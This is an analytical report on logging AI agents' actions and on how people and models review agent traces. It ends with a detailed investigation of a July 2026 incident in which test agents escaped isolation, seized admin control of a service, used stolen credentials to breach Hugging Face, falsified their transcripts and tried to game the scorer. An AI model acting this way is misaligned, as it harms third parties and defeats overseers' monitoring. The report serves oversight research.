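| NIST AI framework | Voluntary | Monitoring in use | About the system's purposes, uses and risks | In test results | Roles in managing risk |
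| NIST SP 800-53, AU-3 | Binding for US federal agencies | Type, time, place, source and outcome | No | No | Anyone associated with the event |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Binding for US broker-dealers | Every customer order, executed or not | No | No | Yes |

None of these instruments expressly requires a record of the agent's belief about two particular invoices, so a firm that wants one will have to decide for itself to keep it.

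### Whether to prescribe a format

Sharif argues that logs should use a common format because those from different vendors are too inconsistent to audit together. For example, one payment agent might log the payment list as an "output" while another logs it as a "task". Shah and Kathrotia also propose a shared format.

European financial regulators already require investment firms to report their trades in a prescribed format, which includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Authorities can then compare trades across thousands of firms. If every firm chose its own fields, the authorities would have to convert the reports to a common format before they could look for market abuse.

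The SEC's experience is evidence against mandating a format for agent logs. In 1997, it required brokers that stored records electronically to use a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. This made sense for optical discs but became awkward as firms moved to ordinary databases and cloud storage. In 2022, the SEC added an audit-trail option to make the rule less dependent on a particular technology. The agency took 25 years to change a requirement that concerned only storage, and a mandatory format for agent logs would contain many more details that could become outdated.

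CEN-CENELEC's draft is also fairly flexible, since it calls for providers to keep reassessing which events they log. This suits agents, whose tools and instructions can change from week to week. But because providers choose what to log, one with something to hide could decide that awkward events aren't relevant.

Sharif's own draft illustrates the risk of adopting a format too early. If a regulator had made it compulsory in March 2026, firms would have had to log a "trust level" defined in another of Sharif's drafts, but could have left out the manager's approval. Changing the format later would mean updating every harness and every tool that reads the logs.

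On this evidence, the law would do better to prescribe what a log contains than how it is formatted. The AI Act already does this for remote biometric identification, and legislators could write a similar minimum list for agents that spend money or make decisions about people. It might include the full arguments of each action, any item the agent left out, the text shown to the approver, and the exact version of the agent.

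The SEC's rules are a similar compromise. Firms choose how to store their electronic records, but when the SEC requests them, they must produce them in a format that commonly used software can read. An investigator can then examine one firm's records without special tools, but comparing many firms' records still takes more work than if all firms used a single format.

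## Whether records help reviewers find errors

The manager approved the payments without opening the first agent's trace, which showed twelve overdue invoices and a payment list with only eleven. Even with the trace open, the manager might not have noticed the discrepancy. In small experiments, better displays of an agent's work have made people faster and more confident, but there is little evidence that they find more errors. Models that review other models' work have different weaknesses, such as rejecting correct work.

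### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The interface shows the agent's plan, describes each action, keeps screenshots and summarises groups of steps. Each participant ran three tasks at once. This table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

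| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart contained two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the section on appetisers |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one |

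In the pizza task, the participant read the log and believed it, so reading more carefully wouldn't have helped. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers said they also relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review. A reviewer who opened the trace only when the final answer looked wrong would have missed the unpaid invoice, because the agent's closing message gave no sign of a problem.

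### Three ways to summarise a run

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right. They could also say that there wasn't enough information to tell.

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions and their order.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
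- **Specification** listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer.

The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
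| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but it took about a third longer. The comparison is weak because each display came with different tasks, and the Specification tasks may have been easier to judge. The researchers treated the study as exploratory and used it to choose a design for a more careful test.

On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least but rated it the most helpful for checking an answer, so their preferences weren't a good guide to what they needed.

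### Showing requirements and assumptions

The third study tested displayed assumptions more directly. The new display kept the full trace and added requirements, assumptions, a short summary and highlighted evidence. Clicking an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot. For the payment run, the display might have listed "invoices 2291 and 2292 are duplicates" as an assumption, with a link to the two records.

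Twelve new participants, again employees of a large technology firm, each judged eight answers from an agent that used GPT-5. Each saw four answers with the new display and four with a version of the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
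|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.92%) | 37 of 48 (77.08%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so the display may have had no effect on either. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it may be too narrow because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent.

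The new display didn't help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

The confidence ratings also became less useful as a warning of missed errors. With the ordinary trace, people rated their confidence at 5.05 on average when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they missed an error. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. If a firm had asked managers how sure they were about an approval, their answers could have helped it spot missed errors with the ordinary trace but not with the new display. Each average for missed errors comes from only 11 judgements.

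These results don't isolate the effect of showing assumptions, because the display changed several other things too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the overconfidence. They wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A working product would need a model to write the annotations, which could introduce further mistakes.

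Participants liked having the assumptions listed and expected the lists to be more useful in everyday work than in the study. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them. Two became suspicious when the list was short or empty, which was reasonable because an agent can list only the choices it identifies. The study also didn't test the other use of assumption entries, which is to trace what depended on an assumption after someone discovers it was false.

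### Links to the evidence

Most of a web agent's trace doesn't help a reviewer check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by hand and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The others included failed attempts, blocked pages and scrolling.

The paper's tool, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to select the pages the agent relied on. It reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the important parts highlighted. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, the reviewer can correct the town on the page and see the new results.

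Fourteen people from a university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answer they believed was right. They used HANSEL for four of these checks. For the other four, they had the agent's answer with ordinary links to its sources. Both versions included the step-by-step trace.

| Measure | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
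| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| All correct submissions | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Average time for a correct submission | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). HANSEL may still improve accuracy, because the study was too small to detect a modest gain reliably. It had 56 judgements with each display, and a study would need roughly 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 82%, assuming the judgements were independent.

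People saved time partly by doing less of the work themselves. With ordinary links, they began about a quarter of their successful checks by opening a separate browser and redoing the task. With HANSEL, they never began that way, and they completed half of their successful checks without leaving the tool. Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants accept an answer after confirming that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether those actions were correct.

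This shortcut depends on the tool showing the right evidence. HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers marked as evidence. It also can't show a page that the agent never opened. In the invoice case, it could have displayed the two invoices but not the delivery notes needed to tell them apart.

Missing evidence can alert a reviewer to a possible error. In one run, an agent named a bar near a Philadelphia museum from memory instead of looking it up. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, which should make a reviewer suspicious. The payment agent did open some relevant records, so only a reviewer who expected to see delivery notes would have noticed that its evidence was incomplete.

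*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a larger gain from VibeTrace, a visual display of coding agents' traces. Twenty people answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten traces. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Participants answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the agent's ordinary log.

This is good evidence that a clearer display helps people find something they are looking for, but a reviewer normally has to decide what to look for. The manager could easily have used the payment trace to find out why the list had eleven invoices when twelve were overdue, but had no reason to ask. LEDGER's layered graphs might also help with such questions, but so far its developers have reported only examples and no tests on reviewers.

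### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In the study of three displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical". People caught the smallest share of errors with the Flowchart, the display that most emphasized process. In the later controlled study, participants justified both correct and incorrect judgements by saying that the plan was sensible.

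A reasonable process is strong evidence of a correct result only if failed runs usually look less reasonable. Suppose that 80% of an agent's runs succeed, and that the process looks sensible in 95% of successful runs and 85% of failed ones. Then the chance that a sensible-looking run succeeded is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

Reading the whole process would raise the reviewer's estimate from 80% to only 82%. If just 20% of failed runs looked sensible, reading it would raise the estimate to 95%.

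The payment agent's process would have looked sensible to most people. It found the overdue invoices, looked for duplicates, asked for approval and handed over the list. The mistake was in a single comparison, which a summary of the main steps wouldn't have revealed.

Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the easiest parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. The manager could likewise have added up the eleven payments, got the total on the screen and felt reassured.

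Still, hiding the agent's process would probably be a mistake. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had children, which the task required. Participants also found the Specification display disconnected from the agent's work, and they consulted the original trace more often with it than with the other two displays.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on what participants said about their own judgements. The Flowchart's low score could also be due to its tasks. A stronger test would give reviewers the same wrong answer with either a careful-looking process or a careless one, and compare how many accept it.

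### When to check

Checking sooner can save time even if reviewers don't become better at spotting errors. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with simulated agents, intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, compared with a single check at the end. When the error came late, intermediate checks increased completion time by 4.5% because the earlier ones had found nothing.

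Each check was also 38% shorter on average, since participants had fewer steps to consider. However, these results measure time and don't show whether people caught a larger share of errors. A study on supervising computer-use agents, cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, also gives reason for caution, because the choice of oversight strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

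People left to decide when to check an agent's work may not choose good times. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted fewer interruptions during tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, but were frustrated when the agent made mistakes on those tasks. A firm would do better to schedule checks based on its records of where the agent has failed.

### Models that reject too much

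A firm could have a model read every trace, which no manager would have time to do. FaithDetector showed that a model can review traces well when it has specific claims to compare with the record. When other reviewing models receive an answer with an account of how the agent reached it, the account can change their decision even if the answer and evidence stay the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The wrong ones broke exactly one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of the assistant's work and the labels on the customer reviews.

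They analysed the decisions using signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. Let H be the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, and F the share of right answers that it rejects. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject.

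For example, a reviewer that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another that rejects 98% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. The two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the second is more inclined to reject. If half of all answers are right, the first reviewer makes the correct decision 84% of the time and the second 74%.

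More detailed accounts had this effect on three of the five models. Together, the five models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, whatever the account contained. But when the customer reviews had no labels, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′, a measure of how well the models distinguished correct from wrong recommendations, hardly changed.

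This table shows the share of correct recommendations that each of the three models rejected. The longest account included a statement that the assistant had verified a particular criterion.

| Reviewing model | No labels: no account | No labels: longest account | Labels: no account | Labels: longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
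| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The labels identified the restaurant that each customer review was about. Without them, about 60% of the reasons models gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they couldn't match the evidence to a restaurant. With the labels, models never gave this reason. They still wrongly rejected some recommendations, partly because they treated a criterion as unmet if no customer review confirmed it.

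Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. With no labels, the longest account raised the false-alarm rate from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but the trend wasn't statistically significant for either model. A firm therefore needs to test the model it plans to use.

A reviewing model's confidence may not show whether its decision is right. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3 respectively, so a firm could send a case to a person when Gemma's confidence is low.

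False alarms are worth accepting if missed errors are harmful enough. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without any account, the models would miss 7 wrong recommendations and reject 195 correct ones. With a detailed account, they would miss none and reject 300 correct ones. The detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

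The experiment used only 19 tasks, and its accounts came from templates, not logs of real work. Reviewers could also see the evidence against each wrong recommendation, whereas the payment agent's trace didn't contain the delivery notes. The near-perfect detection rate therefore shouldn't be expected for hidden errors like the payment agent's. It also doesn't prove that models review better than the people in the earlier studies, who had harder tasks.

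### Letting a reviewer overrule the agent

A reviewer can do more harm if its decision takes effect automatically. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, as reviewers. In the main task, an agent was given seven policies and had to choose the best one for the whole group among those that protected one person from a bad outcome.

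When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, both models replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. A stricter policy let the reviewer overrule the agent only if its written record passed a mechanical check. The record had to show that the original choice broke the protective rule and that the replacement didn't. This policy prevented all of those harmful changes and kept every successful repair of a rule-breaking choice.

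The restriction does more harm when a permitted choice could still be improved. In a second task about public projects, it made such choices less likely to end up as the best option, by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral. It therefore suits clear rules, such as "the run must account for every overdue invoice", better than matters of judgement, such as which supplier to pay first.

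Ali also lengthened the reviewer's form by requiring the reviewer to copy out its recommended policy's total cost to the group. Across 288 cases, Qwen's best choices fell from 23 to 17, while Mistral's rose from 24 to 34. But the share of Mistral's final choices that obeyed the protective rule fell from 99.0% to 94.4%. Mistral didn't follow the required format in 38 cases, so the agent's original choice stood, which may explain some of the drop.

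The reviewing models were unreliable even when given explicit options to keep the agent's choice, replace it or refer it to someone else. In this test, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral replaced all 48. Neither model referred any cases. Larger models might do better, but a firm shouldn't assume that a reviewing model will refer a case just because it has that option.

### Judging whether the agent checked its work

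Reviewers often want to know whether an agent verified its result, and many evaluations use automatic labels to determine this. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested such labels on agents that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator set to return a wrong number occasionally.

Their rule counted a repeated calculation as a check. One of the researchers then reviewed the traces, which gave 81 cases to compare. The researcher could see the automatic labels and, for most traces, confirmed them all at once, so the agreement between the reviewer and the automatic labels may be overstated. The counts below were calculated from the published figures.

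| | Person saw a check | Person saw no check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule found a check | 4 | 12 |
| Rule found no check | 2 | 63 |

The rule and the person agreed in 67 cases, or 82.7%. But checks were rare, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is about 75.8%, so κ is (0.827 − 0.758)/(1 − 0.758), or about 0.29. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the errors came from counting repeated calculations as checks when the agent was stuck in a loop or had entered the same sum twice.

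More human review might not solve this. Two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing earlier labels, and their agreement with each other was also only 0.29. The question may be too vague to answer consistently from a trace. "Did the agent open the delivery notes before it dropped the invoice?" is easier to answer than "Did the agent verify that the invoice was a duplicate?"

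The rule also missed corrections that agents made without repeating the calculation. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 without mentioning the error. It got the right answer, but the rule recorded no check.

Agents were much less likely to correct a tool when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. In a second task, they looked up the energies of molecules. They used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where a lookup returned one and the researchers could tell what happened next. A payment agent would have a similar difficulty with a due date it reads from the accounts. If the date were wrong, the agent's trace would still contain a successful lookup followed by a sensible action, and a reviewer would need another source to discover the error.

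Models also often pick the wrong step when asked where a failed run went wrong, as the tests of failure attribution found.

### Which remedies have support

**Linking claims to evidence** has the best support as a way to save time. People checked answers faster with HANSEL, and models rejected correct work less often when the evidence was labeled. Neither result shows that reviewers catch more errors. For payments, each claim should link to the record that would prove or disprove it, even if the agent never opened that record.

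One simple option is to remove the agent's account before a model reviews the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest this for models that reject too many answers, and their results give it some support, since false alarms were lowest when the reviewing model saw no account. The reviewing model would still need the evidence. Another model could separately check whether the agent had followed the required process.

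**Requiring an independent check** addresses overreliance more directly. The approval screen could ask the manager to enter the number of overdue invoices from the accounts before it showed the agent's figure. The manager would have entered twelve before seeing the agent's figure of eleven. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, and cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that they can reduce overreliance on AI advice.

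Independent checks take time and can still fail. In the HANSEL study, people with ordinary links often repeated the agent's work, but they submitted the right answer in only 17 of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong. Repeating the work was optional, and the tasks were harder than counting invoices, so a simple required check might work better.

Sampling lets a firm spend longer on each run it reviews. A firm with 1,000 payment runs a month and ten hours to review them could spend 36 seconds on each run, or six minutes on each of 100 chosen at random. If 5% of runs contained an error, the sample would include about five of those 50 runs. Reviewers who caught errors at the same rate as in the controlled study (13 of 24) would find two or three, and about 45 others would remain in runs that nobody had read.

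Random sampling is therefore more useful for estimating how often the agent fails than for catching individual failures. The firm could plant known errors to correct the estimate for those that reviewers miss. If reviewers caught 54% of the planted errors and found three real ones in the sample, the best estimate would be between five and six errors per 100 runs. An automatic comparison of invoices with payments could cover the other 900 runs at little cost.

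The firm could also measure whether its records help reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which machine-learning researchers all review the same agent-written paper and code, which contain planted errors. One group can also ask an audit agent questions about the work. Reviewers have an hour to record each error they find, where it is and why it is an error.

For payments, the firm could give every manager the same set of runs, some with a genuine invoice missing, but show the assumption entries to only half of them. It should count how many missing invoices each group finds, how many correct runs it rejects and how long it takes. Unlike the experiments that changed the whole display, this test would isolate the effect of the assumption entries.

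## What logs contributed to real investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Three groups investigated the incident using different logs and published their findings. The logs let them reconstruct most of the intrusion, but OpenAI, which had the fullest records, didn't recognise that its agents were involved until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

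### Three sets of records

| Investigator | Main records | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and logs the agents left on an outside server | 16 and 27 July |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, the models' reasoning and actions, and files the agents stored with another company | 21 July and 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning | 26 August |

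When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which model had driven the intrusion. The companies found out by comparing records. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. A few identifiers that appeared in both companies' logs were enough to make the connection, so neither needed the other's full logs.

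Hugging Face's records were less informative about how many agents took part. Its technical timeline describes the intruder as "the agent". The METR and Redwood investigation put the number at roughly 700 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

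### Checking the 17,600 actions

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* support the total:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
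| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The total includes at least 4,914 actions (28%) from before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. It also covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and most of them achieved nothing, according to a passage of the timeline quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

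The published accounts also give different durations, which are compatible because they measure different things:

| Duration | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Over a weekend" | The spread through Hugging Face's internal systems, mostly on 11 and 12 July |
| Two and a half days | The agents' time inside Hugging Face's systems, from 11 to 13 July |
| Four and a half days | The first recovered action (02:28 on 9 July) to the last (14:14 on 13 July) |
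| Two and a half weeks | The period OpenAI set for the METR and Redwood investigation, from 26 June to 13 July |

### Reading the logs

A person who spent one minute on each action and worked 40 hours a week would need more than seven weeks to read Hugging Face's log. The company used AI agents instead, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. The fuller timeline still took until 27 July, two weeks after the intrusion ended.

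Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A firm that plans to have a model read its logs after an attack should check beforehand that the model will process them.

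Wijk and colleagues had far more text to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days on site. Their analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large part of the data when it drafted a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team expects other errors remain because they couldn't check everything by hand.

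GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the intrusion, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A reviewer from a different model family would have been a useful check.

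The selection of records also affected the team's conclusions. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team had thought that a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned from the larger set that it usually referred to an agent.

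### Missing and false entries

To test how complete the larger set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts preserved a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

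Several gaps remained:

- Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' software environments had been resetting.
- Individual actions had no times. The researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Agents also communicated through other services, which the main record didn't cover.
- The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service that held an earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage.

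At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also showed clear evidence that an agent had falsified a command or result in the record. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, though more careful fakes would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different log, but this isn't clear from either report. Protecting the transcripts from later edits would not have been enough, because the results were already false when they were recorded.

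The two reports also disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found at about 09:40 on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues count two. The METR and Redwood team hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the intrusion "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the automated scorer.

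Their argument draws on the agents' messages and reasoning. Each task required the agent to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. Many also thought their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents hoped to find records at Hugging Face of other attempts at ExploitGym, which might have shown them how the scorer worked.

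The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up a check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. A reviewer who knew only how the test worked would have struggled to explain why the agents went on to attack another company, but the transcripts showed the false belief, much as an assumption entry would.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hugging Face also weakened its wording about what the agents had taken. An earlier version of its timeline said that five datasets contained challenge solutions, while a later one said only that their names and files suggested a connection to challenges and solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such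 corrections are not a failure as long as the organisation dates and discloses them.

The inference about motive is still uncertain. Wijk and colleagues hedged it with "seemed" and couldn't determine why some agents thought Hugging Face's systems might be running the test's targets. An agent's reasoning can also omit what influenced it. The agents' messages to each other are stronger evidence than a later explanation would be, because other agents received them as requests and acted on them.

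In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read in August, the reasoning also showed that many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway. For those agents, this contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's agents had misused its systems before July. Since at least 12 May, agents in training had left each other messages in an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. OpenAI found no evidence linking some of the May activity to the later intrusion, so the May activity is partly a separate case of staff not following up on records in time.

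| Events | When they happened | When staff detected them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages in OpenAI's package service | From 12 May | Around 26 May, and again on 27 June | August |
| Agents gaining administrator control of that service | 26 June | 5 July | August |
| Intrusion, from Hugging Face's side | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July |
| Intrusion, from OpenAI's side | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 21 July |

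The clearest missed opportunity came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the first board or understood the significance of the agents' communication.

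Responders had read the logs and worked out much of what was happening, but their findings didn't reach anyone who both understood the risk and could stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face was faster. Its software detected the intrusion by combining signals from several systems. The agents had spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

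### Whether better monitoring would have helped

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the current system knowing what had happened, and its report doesn't include the number of false alarms the system raises on ordinary runs. The response to the June alert also shows that a warning may have no effect.

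To address that second problem, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. That rule could matter more than a better detector, since responders in June had already identified the source of the activity.

It's unclear from this case how much harm the existing logs prevented. Hugging Face used its records to find the intruders and shut them out, which may well have limited the damage. But part of the attack's decline had nothing to do with Hugging Face's response, because a large share of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents that stopped early, but don't know why.

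There is also no similar incident without logs to compare with this one. Collecting more published investigations wouldn't fully solve this problem. Intrusions that leave no usable record may never lead to a published investigation, so the collection would make logs look sufficient more often than they are.

### Flight recorders and hospital access logs

Aviation has a much longer history of learning from records. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, divers recovered its flight data recorder within days. The data showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In November, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but the planes kept flying. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same system activated. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide, and the US regulator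 let it return to service only after Boeing changed the software.

Investigators could use the flight recorder's data to explain the first crash, but this didn't prevent the second. The response to the crashes depended on institutions that mostly don't exist for AI companies. Government investigators can examine an aircraft's recorders without negotiating terms with its manufacturer, and regulators can ground an aircraft model until the manufacturer fixes it.

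OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood team to investigate, set the dates that the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had no power to require changes. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to also examine the causes of such incidents, including whether training reinforced the behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

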